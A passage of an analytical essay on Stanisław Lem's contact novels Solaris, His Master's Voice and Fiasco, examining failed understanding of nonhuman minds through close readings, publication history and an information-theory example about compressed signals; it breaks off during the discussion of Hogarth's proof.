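# The unknowability of nonhuman minds in Lem's Solaris, His Master's Voice and Fiasco

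## Lem, the three novels and the question they share

*Solaris* (1961), *His Master's Voice* (1968) and *Fiasco* (1986) are novels by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about contact with extraterrestrial intelligence, and in all three the contact fails. Capable scientists meet something that may be a mind, or the work of one, and fail to understand it. The novels all concern epistemic pessimism, the view that some minds may stay beyond human understanding however much data people gather. Whether Lem held that view without qualification and whether it is true are separate questions.

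Lem (1921–2006) grew up in Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine, and studied medicine there and in Kraków. According to the astronomer Ćirković (2021), in *Voice of the (SF) Master*, he gave up the diploma in 1949 because communist Poland drafted its physicians, though The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Lem, Stanisław* credits him with the degree. The job he took in 1947, as a junior research assistant in the Circle for the Science of Science, had more to do with these novels. The psychologist Mieczysław Choynowski led the Circle, which was based in Kraków. In *Chance and Order*, Lem (1984) recalls bringing him a theory of the brain and a philosophical treatise. Choynowski called both nonsense and had him read logic, scientific method, psychological testing and the history of science. The Circle also forwarded parcels of North American scientific books to Polish universities, and Lem read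 the books at night before they were sent on. They introduced him to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, through the work of Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon. Shannon's theory of information measures how much a signal can carry but not what it means, and the scientists of *His Master's Voice* spend most of their time grappling with that difference. Lem traced *Solaris* and the novels close to it directly to this reading, and described them as putting problems of cognition into fiction without oversimplifying the world.

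### The three books

In *Solaris*, humans have spent about a century studying a planet covered by a single gelatinous ocean that behaves as if it were alive and perhaps intelligent. The psychologist Kris Kelvin arrives at the research station above it and finds that the ocean has begun to produce human figures from the crew's memories, among them his dead lover, Harey. Nobody on the station can establish why the ocean produces them.

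The Polish defence ministry's publishing house published *Solaris* in 1961. Joanna Kilmartin and Steve Cox's English translation appeared in 1970. They worked from Jean-Michel Jasiensko's French version, which GLLI's *Speculative Fiction in Translation* (2021) dates to 1966 and other accounts to 1964. In the process, Harey became Rheya, and Kelvin's colleague Snaut became Snow. The official Lem site, Lem.pl, likens the result to the children's game of broken telephone. Bill Johnston, a professor of comparative literature at Indiana University, made the first direct translation in 2011, but legal difficulties confined it to audio and electronic editions until 2024. For four decades, critics who read only English were working from a translation of a translation, so an argument that depends on the exact wording of a line needs checking against the Polish.

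*His Master's Voice* is written as a memoir by Peter Hogarth, a mathematician whom the Pentagon recruits for a secret programme in the Nevada desert. Its scientists have a recording of a repeating stream of neutrinos, particles that pass through matter almost without trace. The stream looks like a message, and the scientists draw some physical results from it, but they never settle what it says or whether anybody sent it.

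Sources give different dates for *His Master's Voice*, but 1968 is the likelier year. Ćirković and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction give 1968, Publishers Weekly's review, *His Master's Voice*, gives 1967, and Wentworth Institute of Technology's library record for the 2020 reprint, *His master's voice*, contains both years. Author Wars' bibliographic listing, *Głos Pana*, gives December 1968 as the date the first printing finished, which is weak evidence but agrees with the majority. Michael Kandel's English translation followed in 1983.

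In *Fiasco*, an expedition from a peaceful and unified Earth travels to the planet Quinta, whose inhabitants have advanced technology and no apparent wish to talk. The crew uses harsher and harsher means to force a meeting. Lem wrote the novel for the German publisher S. Fischer after leaving Poland in the wake of martial law, and it was the only book he wrote on commission. By his own account on Lem.pl, he accepted a large advance before the novel existed, knowing only that it would be about a great cosmic enterprise and end in a spectacular fiasco. The German edition came first, in 1986 by most accounts (1985 in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction), and the Polish and English editions followed in 1987.

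With *Eden* (1959) and *The Invincible* (1964), the three novels make a run of five contact novels over nearly three decades. They form a loose series, sharing a problem and its gloomy outcome but no plot. Lem remarked that the worlds of his middle period, including those of *Eden* and *Solaris*, had no visible connection with the state of things on Earth, and that his later fiction turned back towards it. *His Master's Voice* and *Fiasco* fit his description of the later fiction, since Hogarth works for a Cold War military in the first and the crew in the second believes it has found a cold war on Quinta.

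In 1960 the American astronomer Frank Drake ran Project Ozma, the first radio search for other civilizations, pointing a telescope at two nearby stars and listening for signals. *Solaris* appeared a year later, and *His Master's Voice*, which Ćirković considers perhaps the best novel ever written about such searches, followed in 1968. Listening for signals assumes that other civilizations transmit something and that the listener can tell it from natural noise. If the search is to go beyond detection, somebody must also be able to read the signal. Lem examined these assumptions while the field still took them for granted.

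The Cold War supplied the rest of the setting. Lem had already seen a state decide scientific questions by decree. The Polish authorities of his youth treated cybernetics as a pseudoscience. When he published a summary of the dispute between the geneticists and Trofim Lysenko, whose doctrine of inheritance had Soviet backing, the journal that printed it got into trouble. By the 1980s his concern was the arms race. In *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts* (1986), an interview with the critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, he said the main point of *Fiasco* was the trap that rivals fall into when they do not trust each other to keep agreements. Each side does all it can to avoid being overtaken, and technology that might have been tamed in a less hostile world keeps developing beyond anyone's control.

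### Four ways of failing to understand

The claim that humans fail to understand a nonhuman mind can mean at least four things, and much confusion about Lem comes from not distinguishing them.

The most basic mistake is misjudging whether a mind is present. An observer may overlook a mind or credit one to a process that has none. The ocean of *Solaris* does complicated and partly regular things, but so does weather, and complexity alone does not distinguish a mind from a mindless process.

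A failure to decode comes later, when the observer accepts that a signal carries a message but cannot recover its content. Lem once compared his struggle to read English scientific books with a dictionary to Champollion's work on the hieroglyphs. Decoding normally depends on having something known to compare with the unknown text. Champollion had the Greek version of the same decree on the Rosetta Stone, and Lem had his dictionary, but Hogarth's colleagues have only the signal.

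A reader can understand a message without knowing its sender's purposes, or know the purposes without being able to decode the message. A letter from a stranger offering a large sum of money may be plain in every word and still leave the reader with no idea what the writer wants. A besieging army may be unable to read the garrison's cipher and yet be certain that the garrison wants relief. In *Fiasco* the crew's fatal uncertainty is chiefly about purposes.

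Finally, an observer may lack the concepts needed to express an answer. A dog can watch an accountant work every day for years without ever grasping the idea of a tax return. In its strongest form, epistemic pessimism is the claim that humans stand to some possible minds roughly as the dog stands to the accountant. But some missing concepts can be acquired. An eighteenth-century physician could not have understood a radiation burn because he had no concept of radioactivity, but his successors acquired the concept and could have taught it to him. A missing concept therefore supports the strongest form of pessimism only if humans are unable to acquire it.

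A passage from *His Master's Voice*, reproduced in Wentworth Institute of Technology's catalogue record, shows how easily neglect and incapacity can be confused. The argument is that human civilization assimilates even its own members' ideas badly when they arise outside its main current, so it had little reason to expect to understand a civilization wholly unlike it. This is a fair warning against overconfidence but a weaker argument for incapacity, because ideas outside the mainstream often go unread for lack of interest, and some find readers a generation later. Their neglect doesn't show what people could understand if they tried.

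The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Better instruments or longer observation may let scientists recognize a mind they had missed, and a second text may let them decode the first. Motives sometimes become clear when the other party has to choose between two things it might want. None of this helps when scientists lack the necessary concept, because more data won't supply it. A scientist may be unable to tell which of the four failures she faces, since all of them can leave her with a growing number of observations and no theory that accounts for them.

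### Two habits of inference

Underdetermination means that the same evidence fits several incompatible explanations. If a friend does not answer a message, she may be busy or offended, or her phone may be dead, and her silence is equally good evidence for each. In everyday life the problem rarely lasts, because one can ring her doorbell. It becomes serious when no further test is possible. The scientists in *His Master's Voice* cannot question the presumed Senders, and one of their hypotheses, as Ćirković points out, attributes the signal to a purely natural astrophysical process. After years of work, they still have not ruled it out.

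Anthropomorphism is attributing human thoughts, motives or feelings to something on too little evidence. A man comes home to a chewed slipper and a dog with lowered head and flattened ears, and concludes that the dog feels guilty. He may be right, but the same posture would also fit a dog that has done nothing wrong and has noticed that its owner is angry, and the man has done nothing to tell the two apart. An anthropomorphic judgment may turn out to be correct, because the fault is in how the conclusion was reached. Attributing fear to an animal carefully, with controls for other explanations, is not anthropomorphism in this sense.

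The slipper shows how the two are connected. Underdetermination leaves several possible explanations, and people tend to accept the human one without good reason because it is usually the first to come to mind and the easiest to picture. Rejecting every human comparison is also risky, because an observer who rules out fears or intentions in advance will fail to recognize them if the thing really has them.

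### What an invented case can show

These encounters are fictional, so it is fair to ask what the novels can contribute to a question about the limits of knowledge. Lem's own claims were modest. He agreed with Csicsery-Ronay that many of his works could be seen as models, situations that display a problem well, and he mentioned computer simulation, which lets researchers model things that nobody can calculate directly, such as the formation of galaxies. But he also held that literature and science cannot support each other. A novelist does not have to test a model against reality, as a scientist does, and may pose a question that has no answer.

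Fiction can still show that a belief about minds depends on an unstated assumption, as philosophers' thought experiments do, even though an invented case does not refute the belief about the actual world. Suppose someone believes that enough observation of a mind must eventually produce an understanding of it. If a novelist can describe, without contradiction, a century of competent observation that produces none, then "must" is too strong. The believer has to add a premise, perhaps that all minds have some structure in common, or that minds able to travel or send signals will also want to explain themselves.

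A novelist can also rule out the usual explanations for failed contact. In *Fiasco*, as Lem.pl observes, Lem gave the astronauts adequate technology and it did not help them, so distance and poor equipment cannot explain the failure. Heller (2022), in *Fiasco by Stanisław Lem*, raises another possible cause by asking whether meaningful contact is possible when the two sides do not both want it. Many hopeful arguments about contact assume a willing partner, and *Fiasco* makes that assumption harder to leave unstated.

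Even the claim to coherence needs some care, because a writer can leave out the part where a contradiction would show. Lem conceded to Csicsery-Ronay that he never quotes the mathematics that made Hogarth famous, and he called such things theatrical props. Readers of *His Master's Voice* must therefore trust that first-rate people tried sound methods on the signal and made no progress, and they cannot check whether a better mathematician would have deciphered it. Lem did keep devices he believed unrealizable, such as time travel, out of his serious novels. This is good evidence of what he considered possible, but little evidence of what is likely.

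The novels are not evidence of how often one mind is closed to another. Contact goes wrong in five books, but these don't count as five observations because Lem invented all the endings. He chose the ending of *Fiasco* before he knew anything else about the story. He reported that he began *Solaris* with no idea that an ocean would cover the planet, but he was still the only source of its plot. An estimate has to come from real cases, and there are none yet for civilizations on different planets.

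## Solaris: a century of research without a theory

Solaristics, the science of the planet Solaris and its ocean, began with an orbit that astronomers could not explain. In *Solaris* (Lem, 1970), Kelvin reads this history soon after reaching the station, in a standard work by two invented historians, Hughes and Eugel. The planet circles a red sun and a blue one, and their changing pull should alter its orbit so much that heat or cold would destroy any life there. According to early calculations, Solaris would move closer to the red sun by half the distance between the Earth and our Sun within 500,000 years, and fall into it a million years after that. For forty-five years nobody sent a ship. Then observers noticed that the orbit was stable, although astronomers who repeated the calculations still found that it should not be. Some decided that the observations had to be wrong and tried to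 discredit the people who had made them, or their computers.

An expedition under Shannahan eventually landed on Solaris and worked there for eighteen months. Its physicists found that local gravity changed along with certain transformations in the ocean, and later observers recorded discrepancies in the measurement of time along a single meridian. Since nobody could find anything else that might steady the planet's orbit, solarists concluded that the ocean did it. The inference was reasonable, and probably the best result solaristics ever had, but nobody discovered the mechanism. Human engineers could also produce gravitational fields, but their machines needed nuclear reactions and enormous temperatures, and they could not guess how the jelly-like ocean did it without either.

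The ocean would not need a mind to steady its planet's orbit, just as a thermostat does not need one to hold a room at twenty degrees. Some solarists went further and said that the ocean was in a sense aware of the relativistic physics it used. But using physics does not prove awareness of it, since a child can ride a bicycle without being able to state any of the mechanics involved.

### Alive, and perhaps thinking

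Shannahan's scientists agreed on little except that the ocean was organic. The biologists considered it primitive, a single giant fluid cell surrounding the planet and several miles deep in places. The physicists and astronomers, who had to explain the planet's orbit, thought it might be more complex than any organism on Earth. A conservative group called it a rare geological formation and explained its steadying effect on the orbit by Le Chatelier's law, the rule that a chemical system in equilibrium shifts to counteract a disturbance. A theorist named Civito-Vitta proposed that the ocean had begun as a solution of slowly reacting chemicals and, when the changing orbit threatened it, had gone straight to controlling its surroundings, without passing through the stages of cells, plants, animals or brains.

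By Kelvin's student days, most solarists accepted that Solaris had life in the form of a single organism, its ocean. They classified it as type Polythera, class Syncytialia, category Metamorph, and Kelvin is amused that the whole taxonomy holds one specimen weighing seven hundred billion tons. The ocean has no cells or nervous system, so calling it alive stretched the word, and solarists had no second ocean to compare it with to see whether they had extended the word correctly.

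The argument that the ocean thinks came from the first attempts at contact. Solarists lowered electronic apparatus into the ocean, the ocean altered parts of it, and the recorders registered a flood of signals. Using purpose-built computers and abstract statistics, mathematicians sorted certain frequencies into classes and found structures like those already known from the physics of energy and matter. Many concluded that the planet was one enormous brain engaged in an endless monologue about the nature of the universe, and that their instruments had recorded fragments of that monologue.

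That conclusion goes well beyond the data. Tides also have a mathematical structure, and nobody thinks the sea is calculating them. The ocean had also rebuilt the instruments that recorded it, so the recordings showed that it could alter instruments but revealed little about the activity they were meant to measure. Some of the mathematicians' colleagues objected instead that calling the monologue beyond human understanding revived the old motto *ignoramus et ignorabimus*, "we do not know and we shall not know", before solarists had properly tried to understand it.

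Researchers could not experiment properly because the ocean never reacted to a stimulus the same way twice. Sometimes its impulses nearly blew the instruments apart, and sometimes the instruments picked up nothing. For two years the ocean reproduced parts of the submerged apparatus, and after that it ignored the experiments. It did not react even when a rocket fell on it from a height of 300,000 metres and the nuclear fuel destroyed the plasma within a radius of 2,500 metres.

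Simons (2021), in *A philosophy of first contact*, argues that the solarists lacked the right questions as well as the answers, and that scientists can sometimes overcome this through work. His example is electromagnetism. When Hans Christian Ørsted announced his discovery, researchers across Europe had no language in which to state the result generally, and Ampère and Faraday had to develop one through experiments. The comparison is less encouraging for solaristics than it seems, because the solarists also had no effect that they could produce whenever they liked. A compass needle near a live wire moves every time somebody switches on the current, so Ampère could change one thing and see what followed.

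### Naming the shapes

The ocean on Solaris produces gigantic formations that recur often enough to be classified, and an explorer named Giese sorted them into kinds. Mimoids produce coarse, often exaggerated copies of nearby objects. Symmetriads are huge, short-lived and so intricately regular that solarists compared them to equations built in three dimensions. Asymmetriads arise in much the same way, but observers can make out little in them except trembling and flickering. Geier (1992), in *Stanislaw Lem's Fantastic Ocean*, quotes some of Giese's descriptions. Before a mimoid forms, rings of waves close in from all around like contracting muscle. A symmetriad ends when everything inside it suddenly accelerates, after which the ceilings come down and the air groans out through narrowing passages.

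Giese, a careful observer, died doing his research, in an eruption of the ocean that also killed more than a hundred others. For the first time, people on Earth then petitioned for a nuclear attack on the planet. Nobody established whether the eruption had anything to do with the humans it killed.

His classification showed that the ocean's activity falls into recognizable types, one of which involves copying, but not what any of them was for. Kelvin remembers a school party visiting the Solaris Institute, where a girl of about fourteen asked what the whole thing was for. Her teacher glared at her, and none of the solarists in the room, including Kelvin, had an answer.

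Geier thinks the solarists could not have had a theory. He draws on the psychologist Klaus Holzkamp, for whom things in the human world have meaning because people made them for human purposes, as they made hammers to drive nails. Nobody made the ocean, and it has no place in anything people do, so on this view it simply exists, and asking what it means is a mistake. But people did not build beaver dams either, and they know what those are for. Biologists can say so because they have watched many beavers in many rivers and have seen what happens to a beaver when its dam bursts. The solarists had one ocean, with no known ancestors, rivals or young. They could not find a purpose for it because they had nothing to compare it with, and a second living ocean might have solved that problem.

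In passages that Geier quotes, Kelvin admits that no terminology can reproduce what happens on Solaris and that solarists have never got beyond earthly ideas. Even the word "ocean" is a comparison. But borrowed words need not do much harm. Electricians still speak of a current, and the comparison with water doesn't mislead them because they can use equations to predict what the current will do. The solarists had metaphors but no equations for predicting which shape would rise next, or when.

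### Libraries

Seventy-eight years after research began, by Kelvin's count, the second part of a single reference volume consisted of nearly 1,500 pages of bibliography. Solaristics had split into specialities, and specialists in one could barely follow those in another. Veubeke, who directed the Institute when Kelvin studied there, asked how his colleagues expected to communicate with the ocean when they could not understand one another. New theories continued to appear, including one that the ocean was degenerating after an age of intellectual excess and another that it was a kind of tumour that had devoured the planet's former inhabitants. Administrators began to talk of an honourable withdrawal. The solarist Muntius decided that the discipline was a religion in disguise, with Contact in the place of redemption.

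Culture.pl describes the archives as a façade of titles, councils and catalogues with nothing behind it. Kelvin says much the same when he calls the sum of known facts strictly negative, but the literature he reads contradicts him. Solarists knew the ocean's mass, had linked its activity to gravity, had described its formations, and had ruled out the doctrine that a planet with two suns must be dead. They lacked a theory in the ordinary sense, one that predicted one thing rather than another, so no observation could settle a dispute. A field without such a theory will keep accumulating publications, and its specialists will drift apart because they have no shared result to hold them together. This would happen whether the ocean was beyond human understanding or merely very difficult to understand, so we cannot tell from the state of the library which it was.

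### The station as a laboratory

When Kelvin arrives, only two of the station's three crew members are alive. Gibarian, the scientist he has come to join, killed himself that morning. Snaut, the cyberneticist, is drunk and terrified, and the physicist Sartorius has locked himself in his laboratory with somebody whose footsteps and laugh sound like a child's.

Kelvin finds the plan of an experiment among Gibarian's papers. On four consecutive days, Gibarian and Sartorius had bombarded the ocean with X-rays. A United Nations convention prohibited this, and Kelvin is certain that nobody had asked permission. The visitors appeared soon afterwards. The experiment had no control and nobody repeated it, so it cannot establish that the X-rays brought them, though this is the natural conclusion and every character more or less draws it. The ocean had not reacted to a nuclear accident that did it far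 more visible damage. The X-rays may have had some relevant property that the explosion lacked, or the ocean may have been about to produce the visitors anyway.

In an older case, during Shannahan's expedition, a physicist called Fechner fell into the ocean and vanished, and Berton, a pilot with seventeen years' experience, came back from the search raving. He later described seeing, among other things, a naked infant in the waves. The expedition's council blamed poisonous gas, but a dissenter named Messenger suspected that the ocean had drawn the child out of Fechner's brain. If he was right, the ocean could copy from human minds long before anyone bombarded it with X-rays, and the bombardment was at most a trigger.

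Kelvin's first explanation is that he has gone mad, and the thought calms him because patients recover. Talking to someone would not test this, because strangers in dreams also answer our questions and surprise us, although our own brains invent what they say. To check, he needs an answer that his brain could not have produced. He asks the automatic satellite above the planet for a series of figures on its position against the stars, puts them away unread, and works out the same figures on the station's large computer. When he compares the two columns, they agree to four decimal places. The test is not quite conclusive, because it assumes that a madman cannot do long astronomical calculations in his head, which seems safe, and that he would notice if the two columns disagreed, which is less safe. Still, it rules out any ordinary hallucination, as does the fact that the other men can also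 see the visitors.

### What the visitors are made of

Harey, who killed herself years earlier after a quarrel with Kelvin, is sitting in his cabin when he wakes up. She has the needle mark on her arm. Her dress has buttons but no opening, so he has to cut it off her. She mentions a man Kelvin knew but the real Harey did not. Gibarian's visitor walks barefoot, yet her soles are as smooth as her shoulders. These details fit a copy of somebody's memory much better than a copy of a person, because people remember that a dress had buttons and forget how it fastened. Sartorius draws the same conclusion in a line quoted by LitCharts, calling the visitors "projections materializing from our brains, based on a given individual".

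Kelvin examines a drop of Harey's blood under a microscope powerful enough to show atoms. The cells and proteins look normal, but at the magnification where atoms should appear, he finds nothing. When he destroys the sample with acid, it grows back. In a passage quoted by Geier, Kelvin calls her a kind of super-copy, because her body has structure below the finest level found in a human one. Her cells and proteins mask something made of smaller particles, which the crew decides are neutrinos held together by a field.

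Harey is also the closest thing to a repeatable result in the history of solaristics. After Kelvin tricks the first Harey into a rocket and shoots her into orbit, Snaut tells him that she will come back with no memory of this. She does, in an identical dress, and at last someone has correctly predicted what the ocean will do.

The visitors prove that the ocean, or some process in it, can access memories the men would rather not discuss and use them to build walking, talking bodies out of unfamiliar matter, but not why it does so. Kelvin discusses possible reasons with Harey herself. Her arrival might be a torture, a favour, a friendly or mocking gesture, or an examination under a microscope. He thinks it is most likely something else entirely.

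These explanations are hard to tell apart. Gibarian's death suggests that the visitors were not welcome gifts, but a giver who did not understand people might easily choose wrong. If the visitors were probes, they should report back or change as the ocean learned. Nobody sees either, though nobody knows what a report to the ocean would look like. The visitors might also be a reflex, or no act at all, in the way that an echo is not an act of the cliff. Asking the visitors doesn't help, because Harey has no idea where she came from and could be a spy without knowing it.

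Kelvin comes to think that the ocean copied the deepest imprint in each man's mind without knowing what it meant to him. He imagines humans learning to build a perfect symmetriad and throwing it into the ocean, knowing everything about its construction and nothing about its use. The men had been treating the quality of the copies as evidence of an intention, but a perfect copy of a memory shows only that the ocean had access to it, not that it understood it.

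### Two remedies and one result

The crew then tries another X-ray beam, this time varied in step with a recording of Kelvin's waking brain activity. They hope the ocean will take something from it, though nobody can say what. Geier points out that the recording also contains Kelvin's unconscious processes, which no one can decipher. Kelvin himself fears that he may be transmitting a wish to be rid of Harey that he doesn't know he has. Because the crew cannot fully read the message they are sending, even a clear reply would leave them unsure what the ocean was replying to.

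The other is a device that produces what Snaut calls a neutrino antifield, which breaks up only neutrino systems, that is, the visitors, and leaves ordinary matter alone. *Unspeakable Otherness* (Doubinsky, 2022) introduces it as Sartorius's plan to destroy the ocean with X-rays, but the lines it quotes describe the antifield. Harey, who has learned what she is and has already tried to kill herself by drinking liquid oxygen, secretly asks for it to be used on her. She disappears with a flash and a weak puff of air.

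Critics usually give the device too little credit. The crew formed a hypothesis about what the visitors were made of and built an apparatus that would work only if the hypothesis was roughly correct, and it worked. Human science succeeds here in studying the ocean's creations as matter but fails to explain the ocean's reasons for making them, if there are any.

No visitors come after that, and Geier credits the beam, noting that once the crew has sent the recording the ocean stops making visitors and its black surface takes on new colours. There is some reason to agree. The beam went into the ocean, whereas the device acted only on what the ocean had already made. A visitor destroyed by the device might have returned, as the first Harey did after she was sent away in the rocket, so something has to explain why none did. But the device may have had an effect that the rocket did not. Harey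 was still whole when she went into orbit, while the antifield took its victims apart, and the ocean may respond differently to the two.

The ocean may also have stopped on its own, as it had before, when it copied instruments for two years and then quit. To separate these possibilities, the crew would have had to destroy a visitor before sending the beam and see whether it returned, or send the beam and leave the device switched off. Because the ocean seldom repeats itself, they would have had to do this several times. But they were frightened and wanted the visitors gone, so they ran no controls. The visits ended only once, which isn't enough to choose between at least three possible causes.

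### Mirrors, bodies and a god

After the rocket launch, Snaut tells Kelvin why he thinks the researchers got nowhere. Humans, he says, claim to go into space to look for other civilizations and see themselves as knights on a holy errand of Contact, but they really want more Earth or an improved picture of themselves. The English version of Geier's essay quotes him as saying, "We need no other worlds. We need mirrors." In his view, they have found a mirror on Solaris and cannot bear what it shows them, which is the part of themselves they had hoped to leave at home.

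This remark is shrewd about motives, and it suits the men on the station, each shut up with his own shame. Culture.pl goes further and blames the defeat on human culture and mentality rather than the nature of the ocean, on the grounds that people see only what they expect. Much of the early history supports this, since a doctrine about double suns kept ships away for decades. But the solarists gave up that doctrine, which had gone unchallenged for eighty years, because the planet did not move as the doctrine predicted. They saw something that nobody had expected and argued about it for the rest of their lives. Vanity explains why they were so disappointed, but it hardly explains why they had no theory, since an ocean that never responds the same way twice to the same experiment would have defeated humbler people too.

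A pamphlet that Kelvin finds in the station's library makes the more radical argument that contact between humans and any nonhuman civilization is impossible. Its author, an eccentric called Grattenstrom in the 1970 translation, looked for traces of the human body in relativity, the theory of magnetic fields and other major theories of physics, and claimed to find them everywhere. He argued that even the most abstract science is only a step or two removed from what creatures with our senses, build and physiological limits would naturally think, so a being with a different body would have a different science.

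Grattenstrom's argument is partly plausible. People presumably got the idea of force from pushing things, and the idea of number from handling objects that stay separate, which an ocean might never have had occasion to do. But the last step of the argument doesn't follow, because an idea can apply beyond the experience it came from. Newton applied force to the Moon, which nobody has ever pushed, and physicists work with radio waves, which no human sense can detect. Solaristics itself is a counterexample, since its physicists detected shifts in gravity and time that no human body could have felt. Grattenstrom may be right that human science started from the body, but listing the traces of the body in science doesn't show that science can't go beyond it.

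Kelvin's last attempt to understand the ocean is theological rather than scientific. While waiting for a ship home, he thinks about how he will eventually heal, which Shmoop's *Solaris Chapter 14 Summary* reads as mourning for Harey. When Snaut comes in, Kelvin asks him whether anyone has ever believed in an imperfect god. He means a god whose imperfection is essential to him, not one with human vices like the gods of Greece. This god cannot foresee what his acts will lead to, and he wants to free himself from matter but can't. Snaut suggests that the god might be a child, still playing. Kelvin is not certain that the ocean fits his own description.

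The idea of a god who can't foresee the results of his own acts improves in one respect on the explanations Kelvin listed for Harey. Torture, favour and mockery all assume that the ocean knew how a dead lover's return would affect a man, whereas such a god might produce her without knowing this. But despair is a human feeling and play is what human children do, so Kelvin and Snaut are still using human terms to explain something that may not be like a person. Nor can anyone on the station say what the ocean would do differently if the idea were false.

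Near the end of the novel, Kelvin flies out to an old mimoid and holds out his gloved hand to a wave. The wave hesitates, then flows around the hand without touching it, leaving a thin layer of air between. When he moves, it follows. After several repetitions the waves begin to pass him by, and he knows from the literature that they will ignore him for some hours. The earliest explorers had described the same thing, so the ocean has at least one reaction that anybody can repeat, although the textbooks claimed otherwise. Biologists call it habituation when a creature gradually stops responding to something harmless. This behavior doesn't show whether the ocean is intelligent, because a bored intelligence would act this way and so does a sea anemone.

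## His Master's Voice: a signal that cannot be read

The scientists of *His Master's Voice* have only a recording of neutrinos, whereas the solarists could fly out to their ocean and lower instruments into it. At first everyone took the recording for random noise. According to The Modern Novel's *Stanisław Lem*, scientists ignored the stream until cranks noticed a pattern in it, and Majewski (2013), in *Where is the puzzle?*, credits the discovery to "a few conmen, frauds and madmen". Laserowitz, whom Hogarth thought half mad, held that an artificial signal should contain periodic silences. According to Vannatta (2022), in *His Master's Voice by Stanisław Lem*, Saul Rappaport was the first legitimate scientist to get hold of the signal.

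In a passage of the novel on Culture.pl, Hogarth reports that the signal's whole sequence repeats every 416 hours, 11 minutes and 23 seconds, and that each pass matches the last as closely as instruments on Earth can measure. That is a little over seventeen days, so anyone who recorded for only two weeks would have had only noise. Nothing within a single pass reveals the repetition. The first forty digits of the code that the Project gives Hogarth contain twenty-one ones and nineteen zeros, about what forty coin tosses would produce.

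A small calculation shows how unlikely the repetition is to be chance. Suppose a detector records 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then records 1,000 more. The probability that the first bits of the two blocks match is 1/2, the probability that the first two bits both match is 1/4, and the probability that all thousand match is 2^-1000, or about 10^-301. An analyst who hunts for repetitions makes many comparisons, which raises the chance of a coincidental match. But even if she compares a billion billion pairs of blocks, the probability that any pair matches is at most about 10^-283.

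The repetition rules out chance, but not a natural process that repeats. A scratch on a gramophone record makes the same clicks at every turn, though nobody composed them. In 1967, the year before the novel appeared, the astronomer Jocelyn Bell Burnell found radio pulses that recurred every 1.3 seconds. She and her colleagues half-jokingly labelled the source LGM, for "little green men", but it turned out to be a pulsar, a kind of spinning star. A pulsar's beat is far simpler than seventeen days of irregular digits, so the comparison doesn't make a natural source likely. But an exact repetition shows only that something stores the sequence or goes through the same steps again.

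The signal's repetition does not reveal its content either. Scientists can use a second copy to correct errors in the first, but a second copy of an undeciphered inscription would not help anyone read it.

### Why a message can look like noise

Hogarth thinks the transmission lacks visible structure because its redundancy is probably zero. Redundancy is the part of a message that a reader could guess from the rest, such as the *u* after a *q* in English. Engineers compress messages by removing it, and a perfectly compressed message has none left.

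A hypothetical weather station reports sun on half of all days, cloud on a quarter, and rain and snow on an eighth each, with each day's weather independent of the others. Its engineer gives more common reports shorter codes, using 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. A report then takes 1.75 bits on average, compared with 2 if all the codes were the same length. Half of all reports begin with 0. Of those that begin with 1, half continue with 0, and of those that begin with 11, half end in 0. The next bit is therefore as likely to be 0 as 1 wherever a listener starts, and no statistical test will distinguish the stream from coin tosses if she doesn't have the code table.

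She also cannot tell when she has guessed the table correctly. The bits 0110100 stand for sun, rain, cloud, sun. If she has rain and snow the wrong way round, she reads sun, snow, cloud, sun, an equally plausible run of weather. Because rain and snow are equally common, no length of recording will expose the mistake. Codebreakers normally rely on redundancy to catch such errors, since most wrong keys turn a text into gibberish. Claude Shannon, whose work Lem had read in Kraków, showed that a codebreaker needs more intercepted text as redundancy falls, and that with no redundancy, no amount of text is enough.

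The Project's mathematicians knew that the code came in units of nine signs, which allows 512 different units, but they did not know what any unit meant.

Compression could make a message look random, but noise looks random too, so the neutrino stream's apparent randomness isn't evidence that it is a message.

### The Project and its narrator

The American government responds to the discovery as it once did to the atom, by gathering scientists at an isolated site in Nevada where others had earlier worked on the bomb. Risingshadow's blurb for the novel gives their number as 2,500. A Pentagon representative, Eugene Nye, watches over them. The natural scientists and the humanities specialists form rival camps, each with its own agenda.

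The Project recruits Hogarth only after more than a year, when the specialists are stuck. In a chapter reproduced on Lem.pl, he is given a suite with a desk of presidential size, a calculator partly worked by pedals, and a reference library, apparently chosen by price, that he never uses. His friends on the Project have told him nothing about how they attacked the code, so that he can approach it without preconceptions. This is good practice, because agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently. It works only partly on Hogarth, who keeps guessing at his colleagues' reasoning while he tries to guess at the Senders'.

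Hogarth's account appears after his death, with a note by its editor, Professor Thomas W. Warren. Hogarth says near the start that the Project failed, which removes most of the suspense. He also names cowardice, malice and pride as his basic traits, so a reader may reasonably wonder how far to trust him.

But Hogarth has a better reason to distrust himself than his vices. No one could check a reading of the signal, so he thinks each scientist, himself included, may have drawn his hypothesis from his own psyche, which was possibly damaged. He suggests that an anthropologist studying the scientists might learn as much as the scientists were learning about the neutrinos, and he compares the signal to a Rorschach test, in which people see figures in inkblots.

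Vannatta agrees and goes further, asking why Hogarth failed rather than why the Project did, and blaming a destructive personality that contributed nothing of value. That judgment of Hogarth may be fair, but it can't explain the Project's failure, because some 2,500 other people with different temperaments also failed, many of them before he arrived. His character matters most for claims that rest on his judgment alone, such as his opinion of the Senders. The laboratory results belong to other scientists and would stand without his account.

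### What Hogarth proved

Before trying to decipher the code, Hogarth asked what a sensible sender could put in it. Ordinary language was useless, because every language depends on its speakers' shared life. His colleagues expected mathematics, and scientists outside fiction have proposed mathematical messages for any intelligence to read. But Hogarth thought that pure mathematics conveys nothing about the world and could show only that the sender exists. A recipe for making something would convey more, but it presupposes a particular technology, and technologies change. A description of an object seemed no better, since one can describe any object in infinitely many ways.

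Hogarth got further by considering why the signal repeated without pauses. A sender who wanted attention should have left gaps between repetitions, as Laserowitz had supposed, because an unbroken loop is much harder to recognize as a signal. Hogarth wondered whether the lack of gaps might mean that the message had no beginning or end that mattered, and that one could start reading it anywhere.

Some things can be described from different starting points with the same result. An explanation of the circulation of the blood, for example, can begin with the heart or the lungs. The Project's scientists had already guessed that the signal described what they called a "thing-process", but could not prove it. Soon after joining, Hogarth produced what seemed to be a mathematical proof that the signal described some phenomenon and was not, for instance, a greeting. His colleagues were delighted, but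 Hogarth was less impressed and eventually admitted that he had accomplished very little.

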